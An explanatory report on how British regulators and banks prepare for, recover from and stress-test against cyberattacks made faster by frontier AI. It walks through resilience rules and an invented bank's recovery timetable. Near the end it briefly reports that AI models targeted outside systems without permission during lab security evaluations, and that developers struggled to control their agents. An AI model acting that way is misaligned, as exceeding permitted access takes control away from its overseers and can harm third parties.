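The IMF note's evidence on how fast intruders move comes partly from CrowdStrike, which sells protection against cyberattacks. CrowdStrike reports that intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first machine they broke into to another, down from 48 minutes in 2024. If that is right, a bank that needs an hour to approve disconnecting a machine will often act too late. The IMF economists therefore want banks to limit how far a breach can spread (its "blast radius"), for example by dividing networks into sections so that an intruder in one cannot reach the rest.

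Their evidence that disruption can become systemic is thinner. They mention the failures of the Bank of England's main payment system in August 2023 and the European Central Bank's in February 2025. Both were technical faults that delayed payments, and the second also delayed securities trades, but both systems were working again by the next day. These incidents show that a stoppage can reach core markets and that markets can absorb one lasting several hours.

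The IMF returned to the subject in October, when Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) warned in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* that an incident at a major bank, payment system, cloud provider or software platform could spread and cut people off from payments, trading or their deposits. The Business Index, a newsletter, recast this as a warning of a "confidence shock" in *G7 Will Rehearse AI Attacks on Banks* (2026). That phrase fits the FPC's third channel, but Vamvakidis and Wu put more weight on services that stop working.

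They say that in more than 70% of reported cases in 2026, software makers had almost no time to fix a flaw before attackers used it, over twice the share in 2021. Some of this rise may not be real, because a flaw that became public in 2026 cannot yet appear in the data as one that attackers took 300 days to exploit. If the figures group flaws by the year they became public, the share for 2026 will fall as the slower cases come in. The statistic also covers only flaws that attackers have used, which are a small share of those published.

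In *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, dated 28 August and published on 31 August, Bailey (2026) argued that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks enough to undermine confidence across the whole market. He thought this especially likely because of "highly concentrated third-party service providers", a phrase quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*.

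Unlike the IMF economists, Bailey put much of the responsibility on governments. He wrote that many countries had no protocols for managing the development and release of the most advanced models, and that the risks "will not respect national borders" (reported in Cooban, 2026, *Advanced AI threatens the world's financial system, watchdog says*). The Bank of England, for example, can make British banks recover faster, but it has no say over a model that a company in another country releases, or over a foreign bank that fails to pay a British one.

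### Why no cyberattack has caused a financial crisis

No cyberattack has yet caused a systemic financial crisis. As of March 2024, the Bank of England could not identify any operational failure in UK finance, malicious or accidental, that had led to financial instability. Most past crises began with lenders and investors or with changes in economic policy, according to Brookings' *The future of financial stability and cyber risk*.

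A sceptic can offer a good explanation for this. Financial crises usually involve large losses that somebody has to bear, such as mortgages that borrowers will never repay. Most cyberattacks only delay payments. The money still exists, the central bank can lend until payments resume, and people forgive a bank that quickly restores service. The ICBC attack and the failure of 1985 both fit this description.

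No cyberattack has yet caused a financial crisis, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the chance of such a crisis were 5% a year, there would still be about a one-in-five chance of seeing none in 30 years. Attackers also didn't have the AI models of 2026 during those years. And the attacks on ION and ICBC each stopped one company while its customers, rivals and bankers carried on working, so we can learn little from them about what happens when many firms stop at once.

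The sceptic's explanation also depends on the records being intact. If an attacker quietly changed account balances for three weeks and copied the errors into the backups, the bank could not simply restart, because it would not know which balances were correct. Depositors could then lose money as well as face a delay. This attack is harder than locking files, and criminals seeking a ransom have less reason to attempt it than a hostile state would.

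An attack may be most dangerous when markets are already in trouble. In its October warning, the IMF estimated that in a severe downturn, banks holding 22% of the world's banking assets would fall below their minimum capital requirements, up from 18% a year earlier. Lenders would be nervous about those banks even before any of them reported a breach.

Operational delays worsened a crisis in the UK government bond market in September 2022. Bond prices fell sharply, and funds that managed money for pension schemes had to find cash within days or sell bonds into a falling market. Slow procedures at some of the schemes held up the cash, and some of the custody banks that hold the funds' assets could not keep up with requests. The delays forced more sales, and the Bank of England had to buy bonds to stop the fall. The custody banks had not been attacked. A two-day ransomware outage at one of them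 would have been a nuisance in a normal week, but it could have made that crisis considerably worse.

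## What a bank must do to plan for a breach

The harm from an attack depends largely on how far the intruder gets and how long services stay down, and a bank can reduce both in advance. To plan for a breach, the bank assumes that someone is already inside, perhaps with a working staff password, and works out what that person could reach and how soon it could serve its customers again.

To prevent a breach of the statement app, a bank would install the patch that adds the missing check. A bank that plans for a breach would also limit how many statements one login can download in an hour, so that an attacker gets a few dozen instead of millions. It would decide in advance who may switch the app off and how customers would get their statements in the meantime. These measures don't depend on knowing about the flaw, so they become more valuable when attackers have AI models that find flaws quickly.

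### The rules on operational resilience

PRA rules already require British banks to plan this way. SS1/21, the PRA's guidance on those rules, assumes that disruptions will sometimes stop firms from operating as usual. The rules took effect in March 2022, and banks had until 31 March 2025 to ensure they could meet them in full. The FCA has parallel rules.

A bank must first identify its important business services, those whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to customers or threaten the firm, markets or financial stability. The PRA expects a fairly short list of services to people outside the bank. The list would include outgoing payments but not the payroll department, although the bank also has to protect any internal team that payments depend on.

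The bank then maps each service by documenting the people, processes, technology, buildings and information it needs, including any that belong to suppliers. In the FCA's *Cyber Coordination Group insights 2025* (2026), a summary of discussions among up to 140 firms, security managers said they struggled to keep such maps accurate. Some now map only the systems behind the most critical parts of a service. This saves a lot of work, but an intruder may use a connection the bank left off the map.

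Next, the bank sets an impact tolerance for each service, which is the most disruption it may accept. The tolerance must include a length of time and can also include the number or value of payments. It is based on how much harm a disruption would do, so the bank ignores how likely one is. The PRA and the FCA are concerned with different harms, so one service can have two tolerances. In a PRA example, a firm that looks after securities for fund managers judges that customers could suffer after six hours, but that its own soundness would be at risk only after eight. It invests enough to meet the six-hour limit, which also meets the eight-hour one.

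Under the FPC's own standard, which one of its members explained in a Bank of England speech, banks must be able to make critical payments on the intended date, even in a severe but plausible disruption.

Finally, the bank tests whether it can stay within its tolerances. It assumes that a disruption has already happened and tests how it would recover. The tests should cover incorrect data as well as unavailable systems, because a payment service that runs on unreliable data does not count as within tolerance. The PRA also wants banks to test scenarios in which they expect to fail, and boards must be able to justify any failure they accept. A bank can therefore miss its tolerance in an extreme test without breaking the rules.

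"Severe but plausible" has no fixed meaning. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report July 2026* (2026), the FPC wrote that frontier AI may change what counts as severe but plausible by making faster, larger and more correlated disruption more credible. The rules can therefore become stricter as attackers improve, without anyone rewriting them. But the PRA accepts that rapid technological change may be a reason for missing a tolerance, since improvements take time. A bank unprepared for a new AI model could try to use this as an excuse.

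A year after the 2025 deadline, the FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026) said that many firms would find it a "complex challenge" to stay within tolerance in a severe cyberattack. Companies in other industries have taken far longer than a day to recover. After attacks in 2025, the retailer M&S took no online orders for more than six weeks and the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production for about five. The FCA counts such attacks among the plausible scenarios that financial firms should consider in their tests.

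### A day without outgoing payments

Suppose Northbank, the invented bank whose missing payments left its neighbours short of reserves, has set a tolerance of 24 hours for disruption to outgoing payments. At 02:00 on a Tuesday, its monitoring software detects a login to an administrator's account from an unfamiliar machine. The night analyst phones the administrator and by 03:30 is sure that someone else is using the account. At 04:00 the analyst disconnects the payment machines from the rest of the network.

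If CrowdStrike is right that intruders take an average of 29 minutes to reach a second machine, two hours gives them ample time to do so. At 05:30 engineers find altered files on the server that creates payment instructions.

At 06:00 the executive in charge has to decide whether to stop all outgoing payments. If she lets them continue, the intruder may be able to send customers' money abroad. If she stops them, wage payments and house purchases will stop too, possibly because of a false alarm. She decides to stop them, and the 24-hour period starts then.

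The PRA's guidance supports her. It says that suspending a service can do less harm than continuing it when a bank cannot trust the data, and that a tolerance should not force a bank to restart too soon. Even so, the FPC member recalled too many cases in which capable staff knew what to do in a crisis but held back for fear of blame. A bank should therefore name the person who can stop payments and a deputy for the night shift, and promise not to punish either of them for a reasonable false alarm.

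The table shows what Northbank has to do next (all figures are invented).

| Step | Hours needed | Finished at | Hours since payments stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out how the intruder got in and what they changed, and shut them out | 6 | Tuesday 12:00 | 6 |
| Rebuild the payment machines from bare metal | 8 | Tuesday 20:00 | 14 |
| Restore data from the last clean backup | 3 | Tuesday 23:00 | 17 |
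| Check the data | 10 | Wednesday 09:00 | 27 |
| Restart, beginning with small test payments | 2 | Wednesday 11:00 | 29 |

The tolerance runs out at 06:00 on Wednesday, seven hours into the data checks. The checks take so long because the last clean backup dates from 22:00 on Monday, and the bank handled 40,000 payments between then and the shutdown. Computers can match 99% of them with the payment systems' own records, but staff must investigate the other 400. At 15 minutes each, that is 100 hours of work, or ten hours for a team of ten.

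With 20 people, the checks would take five hours and Northbank would finish after exactly 24 hours, with no margin. It would do better to start the checks at noon on Tuesday, on a separate clean computer, while engineers rebuild the payment machines. The checks would then finish before the rebuilt machines were ready, and payments would resume after 19 hours. This change requires few extra resources, but a bank that has never rehearsed the whole sequence may not notice that the change is needed.

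Even the better plan fails the FPC's standard for critical payments. CHAPS, the UK's main system for large payments, normally closes at 18:00, when Northbank's engineers are still rebuilding. The bank needs another way to send the most urgent payments that day. If there are 500 and staff can send 50 an hour from a small separate system, they have to start by 08:00. They also need a list of payments that the intruder could not have altered.

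The first figure in the table is the least reliable. *Principles for Data Recovery From a Severe Cyber Scenario* (2023), a paper from SIFMA, the American securities industry's trade body, separates the parts of a recovery that a firm can rehearse, such as bare-metal rebuilding, from those that depend on the incident, such as finding and removing the intruder. If the investigation took 20 hours instead of six, Northbank would need 33 hours even with the better plan.

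### Limiting how far an intruder can get

In a divided network, machines in one section can connect to another section only by approved routes. An intruder must get through each barrier and may set off an alarm every time. This is especially useful against the AI agents that criminals used in autumn 2026, which produced a lot of detectable activity. Dividing an old bank's network takes years, because programs rely on connections that nobody has documented, and blocking the wrong one stops a service. The barriers fail if an intruder takes over something that crosses all of them, such as the backup software or the system that checks staff passwords.

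Limited access rights make a stolen password less useful. A clerk's account cannot change the payment software, and an engineer might get that power for one hour, for one task, after a colleague approves it. These limits slow staff a little every day, and sometimes much more in an emergency. When Facebook accidentally cut its data centres off from the internet in October 2021, its own security measures delayed the engineers who had to enter the buildings and change the settings. Banks keep accounts with wide powers for emergencies, but intruders look for those accounts too. Permissions also tend to accumulate as people change jobs, unless someone regularly removes the old ones.

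### Getting services back

Criminals who want a ransom often try to destroy the backups first, so that the victim has to pay. An immutable backup can't be changed or deleted for a set period, even by the bank's own administrators. The bank has to pay for a lot of storage, but the time it takes to restore the data can be a bigger problem. If Northbank has 500 terabytes and can restore ten an hour, restoring everything would take more than two days. It could restore the payment service's 30 terabytes in the three hours shown in the table, but only if it has already worked out which data the service needs.

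An immutable backup also preserves any errors that were in the data when the bank copied it. If the intruder had been altering records for three weeks, the last clean copy would be three weeks old. Northbank would then have to check 504 hours of payments instead of eight, or 63 times as many payments if traffic was steady. That would take 6,300 hours of work, or more than two and a half days even with 100 people on shift around the clock. The bank could spot such changes much sooner by comparing its records with those of the payment systems every day. It also has to keep backups for longer than an intruder is likely to remain hidden.

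*Cyber Threats and Data Recovery Challenges for FMIs*, from the London clearing house LCH, adds that recovering from corrupted data requires coordinating with other firms. If Northbank restores Monday night's records, they will not match the records of the banks it has paid since.

Bare-metal recovery protects against anything the intruder has hidden on the old machines. The bank needs spare machines in a clean environment, trusted copies of hundreds of programs, a record of all their settings, and staff who have practised reinstalling the programs in the right order. Firms told the FCA that tests on live or replica systems revealed network settings and firewall dependencies that might otherwise emerge only in a real incident.

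A bare-metal rebuild fails if the intruder has tampered with the trusted copies. In 2020 attackers hid a back door in official updates from the software company SolarWinds, so a customer who reinstalled the genuine product would have reinstalled the back door. A rebuild can also bring back the flaw that let the intruder in. An attacker with an AI agent might find it again within hours, so a bank should fix the flaw before reconnecting a rebuilt system.

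A separate fail-over system could let Northbank send payments while the investigation continues. Most large banks already have a second data centre, but it is designed mainly for fires and power cuts, and it copies every change from the first centre within seconds, including changes an intruder makes. A fail-over system for cyberattacks needs its own machines and passwords, and preferably different software, and it should accept data only after checks. The bank has to run two payment systems and update both whenever a product or rule changes. If the two systems share a supplier or a software flaw, one attack could still stop both.

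Ordinary copies may not survive an attack, as the shipping company Maersk found in June 2017 when malicious software called NotPetya wiped its computers. Maersk kept the records that control staff logins on many servers around the world. These servers constantly copied one another, and NotPetya destroyed nearly all of them. One survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected it. Maersk used that copy to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. Even this impressive recovery would have been nine days too slow for a bank with a one-day tolerance.

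### What the authorities have advised

The Bank, the PRA and the FCA first gave detailed advice on recovery in *Effective practices* (Bank of England, 2025), published on 20 October 2025, before the AI models of 2026 existed. The advice draws on methods they had seen in firms' assessments of their own resilience. *Bolstering resilience* (Aslam, 2025) lists immutable backups, bare-metal recovery and a segregated third site among these methods. Some firms restore the most critical data first, as Northbank does. The most advanced firms also set tolerances by the type and value of payments, which helps them decide which payments to send first when they cannot send them all.

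The advice covers two problems that Northbank's timetable leaves out. First, an attack may disable the bank's own email and phones, so firms test other ways to reach customers, regulators and the public. Second, a bank cannot rebuild a supplier's systems, so the best-prepared firms require important suppliers to be as resilient as they are. If a supplier cannot prove its resilience, the bank can arrange to switch to another supplier or its own systems, prepare to do the work by hand, or learn to restore the service itself if the supplier loses the data.

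Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and PRA joint publication* (2025) notes that most of the examples came from large, complex firms. These examples are good evidence that the methods are feasible, but not that the average bank could use them successfully in a crisis.

The joint statement of 15 May 2026 applied the existing advice to frontier AI. The Bank, the FCA and the Treasury told boards to learn enough about the risks to direct spending, especially on systems that suppliers no longer support, and to consider whether their insurance was appropriate. They also told firms to be able to fix large numbers of flaws quickly, including in suppliers' products and open-source software, and to limit what an attacking AI model could reach.

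The FCA's text has only two sentences on recovery, and their only specific advice is to read the October 2025 practices. The authorities were therefore still relying on recovery advice from the previous autumn a month after Anthropic disclosed Mythos. By July the FPC was asking whether the current recovery standard was still adequate.

### Whether one bank could take over another's basic functions

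When a bank runs out of money, deposit insurance gives customers access to their savings. In her June speech, Breeden asked what the equivalent should be when a cyberattack stops an otherwise healthy bank. One possibility was a system that lets one institution take over another's basic functions, as in Ukraine's "Power Banking".

The National Bank of Ukraine announced that programme in December 2022, when Russian strikes on the power grid were causing long blackouts. Banks kept a shared network of branches open with generators and backup communications, so people could still get cash and other basic services. The case for a British version is that people could still buy food during an attack, so customers of other banks would have less reason to rush to withdraw their money.

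However, a blackout is easier to deal with in one respect, because it closes branches but leaves the bank's records intact. A cyberattack can leave a bank with no reliable record of what each customer has, even if every branch stays open. Another bank would need recent, trustworthy copies of Northbank's accounts in a format its own systems could read. Sheltered Harbor, an American industry body, has defined standard file formats for protected copies of account data. British banks could do the same, but a store with copies of many banks' accounts would be a very attractive target.

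A simpler scheme could work without the balances, so it could start on the first day even if Northbank's records were unusable. Other banks could lend each of Northbank's five million customers up to £200 after checking their identity. They would lend at most £1 billion, and if customers failed to repay 2% of that, the loss would be £20 million. Somebody would have to agree in advance to bear that loss, and criminals would certainly try to claim other people's £200.

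Large payments are much harder to move. Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025) reports the Bank's conclusion that wholesale payments, those between financial institutions and other large organisations, "may not be substitutable or portable" because the services are complex and made to order. The rescuing bank might also run the same vulnerable software, or have too little capacity if three banks failed at once. A British Power Banking scheme would therefore be most useful for cash and everyday spending after an attack on one bank. It would do little about the shortage of reserves that Northbank's missing payments cause at other banks.

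### Whether to require separate systems or bare-metal rebuilding

Breeden also asked whether key firms should need completely separate fail-over systems or the ability to rebuild core systems quickly from bare metal. In July the FPC raised similar options, including a "stand-in facility" that would deliver a minimum level of service.

The main argument for a separate payment system is that Northbank has no other way to make critical payments on the day of the attack. A regulator could justify making it compulsory because most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose the system costs £40 million a year and would prevent an outage with a 5% chance of happening each year. The outage would cost Northbank £200 million and everyone else £1 billion. Northbank's expected saving is £10 million a year, so it would not buy the system voluntarily. The expected saving for the whole economy is £60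 million a year, so a regulator would have good reason to require it.

These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If the yearly chance of the outage is 2% instead of 5%, the total saving falls to £24 million, less than the system costs. If the chance is 5% but a third of attacks would disable both systems because they share a weakness, the saving is £40 million, which only just covers the cost. Nobody yet knows the probability of an AI-driven attack on this scale. A rule could also create a new shared weakness if most banks met it by buying the same fail-over product.

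The FPC has said that spending on cyber resilience can be a significant barrier to smaller banks' growth, and a failure of their payments would usually do less harm to the financial system. These are good reasons to limit any such requirement to key firms, as Breeden suggested. Limiting it to critical payments would also reduce the cost, because a system that can send 500 urgent payments is much cheaper to run than a copy of the whole bank.

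Requiring banks to be able to rebuild from bare metal would cost less, because they would need spare machines and practice but not a second system in constant use. The industry group SIFMA objects in its paper that no firm can prove it would meet a general recovery deadline, because incidents vary so much. SIFMA represents firms that would have to pay for such a rule, but its objection is sound, as Northbank's uncertain investigation time shows.

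That objection applies to only one kind of rule, though. Regulators could set a time limit for the rebuild alone, measured from the moment the bank has trusted copies and empty machines. Banks could rehearse the rebuild while supervisors watched. Requiring this of key firms would be sensible now, because it would help after ordinary ransomware as well as an AI-driven attack, but it would not guarantee that payments resumed within a day. The case for compulsory fail-over systems is strong for critical payments, but for whole banks it depends on a probability that nobody can estimate well.

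### The consultation

In its July report, the Bank announced that it and the PRA would consult on how firms manage cyber and technology risk, with frontier AI among the topics considered. The three authorities' draft guidance of 19 November appears to be the result. The guidance covers preparation and recovery, according to Investment Week's *UK regulators set cyberattack expectations as incidents rise* (2026).

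Shepherd reports that Katharine Braddick, now head of the PRA, said regulators needed confidence that firms could "detect, contain and recover quickly from incidents". But neither the draft nor the accompanying practices on AI add rules, so Breeden's questions about compulsory recovery systems remain unanswered.

If the final guidance takes the same form, a bank without a separate fail-over system or a rehearsed bare-metal rebuild will not break a specific rule. Supervisors can still ask how the bank would stay within its impact tolerances and require it to fix any weakness. To make either method compulsory for all key firms, the PRA would normally have to propose a new rule and consult again, which could take many months.

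## How British authorities test banks against cyberattacks

A bank can show supervisors its plan for recovering from a cyberattack, but nobody knows whether the plan works until someone tries it. British authorities test banks' defences and plans in three ways. In CBEST and a similar scheme called STAR-FS, hired testers attack a firm's live systems to find out whether they can get in and whether anyone notices. In the Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST), firms work out how they would restore services after a severe disruption and how their failure would affect others. In SIMEX, a series of rehearsals, firms and authorities practise handling a crisis together.

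### How testers attack a live bank

CBEST began in 2014. Its purpose, according to the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024), is to help firms identify, understand and fix weaknesses. Regulators ask a systemically important firm to take part. The firm appoints a small control group, the only employees who know about the test. The firm and the regulators agree which important business services the testers will target.

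The firm then hires outside researchers and testers. The researchers collect what an attacker could learn from job adverts, social media and leaked passwords, and write scenarios based on criminals or hostile states that might plausibly attack the firm. The testers then act out those scenarios over several weeks.

If the scenario for Northbank is a gang that wants to send fraudulent payments, the testers might email an employee a fake invoice, capture her password, log in and look for a route to the payment software. They stop before sending any money and keep evidence that they could have sent it. The control group can halt the test at any time, because a mistake on a live system could cause a real outage. If the testers get stuck, the group can also give them the access they need, so that the bank still learns what an intruder could do with it.

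Afterwards, the testers compare their record of the attack with the alerts the bank's security staff received. This shows which steps the staff noticed and how long they took to react. The bank then writes a plan to fix the weaknesses, and supervisors follow its progress.

CBEST takes up a lot of regulators' time, which limits how many firms they can test. They introduced STAR-FS (Simulated Targeted Attack & Response for the Finance Sector) in 2024 to bring the method to a wider range of firms. Firms manage STAR-FS tests themselves, with less involvement from regulators.

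### What the testers found in 2025

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic*, the latest published findings, covers 13 assessments of banks, insurers, asset managers and market infrastructures, such as payment systems and clearing houses. It counts 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per assessment.

The 469 figure counts tactics, not break-ins. A tactic can be as small as finding a password in a shared folder, and one attack can combine dozens of them. The Bank doesn't say how many attempts failed, so readers can't calculate a success rate. This is the first time the Bank has published this kind of analysis, so there is no earlier count to compare this one with.

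Testers found that employees kept passwords in spreadsheets and that help desks did little or nothing to check who was calling. Some firms had not installed patches, gave administrators wider access than they needed, or failed to separate software development systems from those that serve customers. Poorly adjusted monitoring missed the early stages of attacks and, in some cases, data leaving the network. The testers most often simulated attacks that came through a supplier, deceived staff or involved a malicious insider.

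Firms had also scored their own use of threat intelligence, which is information about likely attackers and their methods. On average they beat their targets in every category. These scores are much weaker evidence than the test attacks, because firms were marking their own work and knowing about a threat does not fix the weaknesses it exploits. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* similarly reports that banks use public lists of known flaws, yet testers still found unpatched systems.

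These problems are old. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* "again" stressed basic security maintenance. The same findings can recur even if banks have improved, because regulators test different firms each year and skilled testers nearly always find something. But regulators think many firms fix the particular fault without fixing its cause, such as an incomplete list of the firm's machines. They want firms to check that a repair reduces the risk before calling it finished.

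The AI agents that the NCSC saw in autumn 2026 look for the same ordinary weaknesses, so fixing them would be well worth the effort for banks. The findings are a poorer guide to how banks would fare against the newest models, because all 13 assessments took place in 2025, before Anthropic disclosed Mythos. The regulators published the results in January 2026 without adding any new expectations of firms, according to A&O Shearman's *UK regulators publish joint 2025 CBEST thematic report* (2026).

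### Working out the damage to others

CBEST testers attack one firm and stop before doing harm. In a stress test, the Bank asks a group of firms to assume that the harm has already happened. The firms model the effects, send data to the Bank and discuss their responses in workshops. The Bank then considers whether the disruption could threaten financial stability through stopped operations, missing money or lost confidence.

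In the 2022 test, providers and users of a retail payment scheme modelled a disruption that left payment data unreliable. The main lesson, according to the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, was that as well as a backup route for payments, firms need ways to reduce the harm when a payment cannot go through, such as providing credit. If Northbank cannot deliver a nurse's wages, for example, her own bank could extend her overdraft until they arrive.

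This finding led the FPC to change its impact tolerance for payments in March 2023. In a 2025 Bank of England speech, an FPC member said that firms unable to make critical payments on time should be able to limit the effects on households and businesses. The policy change is better evidence of the stress test's value than general praise from participants.

The 2024 test used unreliable data again, this time in wholesale payments and settlement. It produced three main findings, which the Bank published in July 2025:

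- Many firms needed a better understanding of how their own disruption could affect financial stability. The Bank added a method for working this out to its report.
- Firms needed to understand what disconnection involves. If Northbank is infected, a clearing house may want to cut every link to it, but keeping a few safe links open could let the most important payments continue.
- The FCA clarified how its principle of treating customers fairly applies when a firm puts some transactions first to protect financial stability. Without that, a bank might hesitate to send one large payment to a clearing house ahead of a thousand customers' smaller ones.

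None of this shows which banks would recover in time. The Bank treats these tests as exploratory, sets no pass mark, and publishes common findings rather than results for named firms. By contrast, it publishes each bank's results when it tests whether banks have enough capital to survive a recession. Secrecy is more justified for cyberattack tests because a list of slow banks would help attackers choose a target. However, the Bank could safely publish how many participants expected to restore payments within a day, so outsiders could see whether the number improved from one test to the next.

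In July 2025 the FPC approved broader aims for the tests, which the Bank renamed CORST. They will cover more than payments and settlement. The Bank will invite all systemic firms in rotation, and outside organisations will join as observers and advisers. Taking part is voluntary, which probably makes firms more candid. But a bank that expects to do badly can decline, so the results may make the sector look stronger than it is.

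### Rehearsing together

Banks can collectively make a crisis worse even if each one makes a sensible decision. Suppose Northbank reports a breach and 40 other firms disconnect from it. After Northbank rebuilds its systems, each of the 40 sends its own security questions and waits for the answers before reconnecting. Northbank's staff then spend days answering them while customers wait for their money.

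SIMEX exists to expose problems like this. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), which the Bank chairs jointly with UK Finance, organises the exercises. Participating firms respond to an invented crisis, and the organisers examine the combined effect of their decisions. An earlier British exercise, Waking Shark II in 2013, led to a recommendation that a single industry body should coordinate communications during an attack, a need that testing one bank alone would not have revealed.

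SIMEX24 simulated a major infrastructure failure that forced the whole financial sector to shut down and restart. The FPC member said the power cut in Spain and Portugal in April 2025 had since shown that such a scenario was plausible. The blackout didn't affect Britain, so it didn't show how well British firms would restart.

The speaker could point to working arrangements as well as lessons. CMORG's Sector Response Framework gives firms a way to alert one another quickly and agree on a response. Its Reconnection Framework helps a firm rejoin the system safely after an incident, so Northbank could satisfy the 40 firms with one agreed set of evidence. The authorities have a similar framework for coordinating among themselves. But the speech contained no measurements from SIMEX24, such as how long the simulated restart took or how many firms completed it, so it is hard to judge from the speech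 how ready the sector was.

Business Quarter reports that in October 2026 CMORG ran an industry-wide simulation of disruption at a global cloud company. This was presumably SIMEX26, because the Bank said that its 2026 stress test, which used the same kind of scenario, was aligned with SIMEX26. Using the same kind of scenario for both makes sense because a rehearsal shows what people decide under pressure, while a stress test gives firms time to calculate the damage.

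### The plan for 2027

The Treasury Committee called for AI-specific stress tests in January 2026. On 1 April, shortly before Anthropic disclosed Mythos, the Bank told the committee it was working to include AI scenarios in several of its tests. Bailey repeated this in his July letter to the committee. The Bank was also considering AI scenarios for CBEST and STAR-FS, according to UK Finance (2026).

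In its *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November, the Bank of England judged that cyber and operational risks had "risen significantly". It pointed to more sophisticated AI agents, better open-weight models and recent incidents in which developers had struggled to control their agents. Business Quarter reports that the Bank also used the report to confirm a frontier AI scenario for the 2027 CORST. Participants will examine how an AI-related disruption could affect financial stability and how individual firms and the wider sector would restore services.

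| Stress test | Scenario | Participants | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Unreliable data in a retail payment scheme | Providers and users of the scheme | March 2023 |
| 2024 | Unreliable data in wholesale payments and settlement | Providers and users of wholesale services | July 2025 |
| 2026 | Disruption at a cloud company and other suppliers | Systemic firms that volunteer | Due in summer 2027 |
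| 2027 | Disruption involving frontier AI | Not specified | Not specified |

Business Quarter's account of the plan includes no list of firms, start date or detailed scenario. The biggest open question is what the AI will do in the scenario. Simulating the use of AI to steal passwords from one bank would add little to the earlier tests. A flaw in shared software that lets an attacker corrupt payment records at five banks on the same morning would be a much harder problem. The Bank also has to decide whether firms will face a fixed script or an opponent that can react.

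The 2026 test started in April, and the Bank expects to publish its findings about 15 months later. If the 2027 test follows the same timetable, the public will not see its findings until summer 2028, more than two years after the Bank told Parliament it was working on AI scenarios. Participants will learn from the workshops sooner, but other banks will have to wait unless the Bank publishes early lessons.

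The Bank may also run a different kind of AI test. Its system-wide exploratory scenarios examine how banks, investors and asset managers would affect one another in a financial shock. Claims Journal reports that AI is one option for the next scenario, but the Bank has not decided. Officials are concerned about several AI risks, including trading agents that all sell at once and a collapse in AI companies' share prices, so the test might have little to do with cyberattacks. The current round, on private markets, already includes a fall in AI valuations and is due to finish in 2027.

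### What an AI scenario should include

In July Bailey wrote that future tests would probably need to give more weight to disruption at several firms at once and to linked failures among technology suppliers. They would also have to examine whether existing tools and coordination arrangements are good enough if AI leaves less time to find, contain and recover from an attack.

The 2026 cloud scenario already covers part of this, because many firms depend on the same few cloud companies. But a cloud failure does not involve an attacker trying to stop banks from recovering. An attack on several banks can also create shortages that no bank would discover by testing its own plan. Suppose ten banks have contracts with the same incident-response company, which employs 60 specialists, and each bank's plan relies on 20 of them. Every plan works if only one bank needs help. If five banks call in the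 same week, they need 100 specialists, and if the company serves the first three in full, the other two get nobody. The Bank can find such overlaps only by asking all the firms which suppliers they would call and combining the answers.

A scenario can also give participants less time to respond. Northbank's staff took two hours to disconnect its payment machines after the suspicious login. The Bank could allow participants 20 minutes and assume that the intruder has altered the payment records if they take longer. Participants usually know the date of a rehearsal well in advance, so the right people are at their desks. Calling the duty manager at 2 a.m. on a Sunday would better test whether anyone has the authority to stop payments.

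Making the attack adapt is harder. A written scenario fixes the attacker's actions in advance, whereas a team playing the attacker could respond to the banks' decisions. Northbank's improved plan gets payments running again after 19 hours. If the team then broke in again through a second flaw and Northbank had to repeat the whole process, it would need 38 hours in total and miss its 24-hour tolerance. A bank that had looked for related flaws before reconnecting might avoid the second attack, but under a fixed script that search would not improve its result.

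But each bank would face a different attack, so the Bank could not compare their results fairly. It could instead give every bank the same attack on the first day and let the attack change on the second. The Bank could then compare recovery times for the first day and learn from the banks' decisions on the second.

CBEST needs different changes. Human testers usually work slowly to avoid detection, whereas the AI agents of autumn 2026 were fast, thorough and noisy. A bank that is good at spotting human testers could still be poor at stopping AI agents. Letting testers use a frontier model would make the tests more realistic, but it would be risky on a live payment system because the bank could lose control of the model. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that models had targeted outside systems without permission during security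 evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute (AISI).

Testers could run the agent on a copy of the bank's systems instead. The test could not then take the real systems down, but a copy tends to leave out the forgotten connections and old passwords that a real intruder would use. It would be reasonable to start with copies and then let the agent search live systems for weaknesses, with a person approving any step that could change data or interrupt a service.

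### Whether the tests can keep up

EU law requires financial firms selected by authorities to undergo a test like CBEST at least every three years. If British regulators tested each large firm once every three years, in an even rotation, only two in nine would have been tested between Anthropic's disclosure of Mythos and December 2026, eight months later. At AISI's pre-Mythos rate of progress, the length of hacking task that models can complete would grow about 200-fold in the three years between tests. Task length is only a rough measure of danger to a bank, but a three-year-old test would be a poor guide to whether current attackers could get in.

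The authorities' main answer, which Bailey gave in July, is that their rules already assume some attacks will succeed. This is a good answer for recovery, because the time Northbank needs to rebuild its payment machines depends mostly on its own staff, backups and equipment. A measurement from 2026 would still be useful in 2028 unless the bank had changed its systems. AI-enabled attacks could make it less reliable by corrupting more data or hitting more banks at once, but the bank would still have a starting point.

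For break-ins, the authorities rely on updating the tests and on contact with firms between tests. The Bank is revising CBEST to reflect what attackers can now do, and researchers already write new scenarios for each assessment. Supervisors also question firms about their preparations. In July the Bank set up the Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum, where financial firms with access to advanced models exchange information with regulators, the Treasury and the NCSC, according to Business Quarter. The forum can get a warning to those firms in days. Smaller banks without such access need the information at least as much, so the forum's value depends partly on how quickly its members pass it on.

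Bailey has also called for more international coordination on testing frontier models before their developers release them widely. This would give those who design bank tests some notice of what attackers might soon be able to do, although for an open-weight model that notice would last only until its release.

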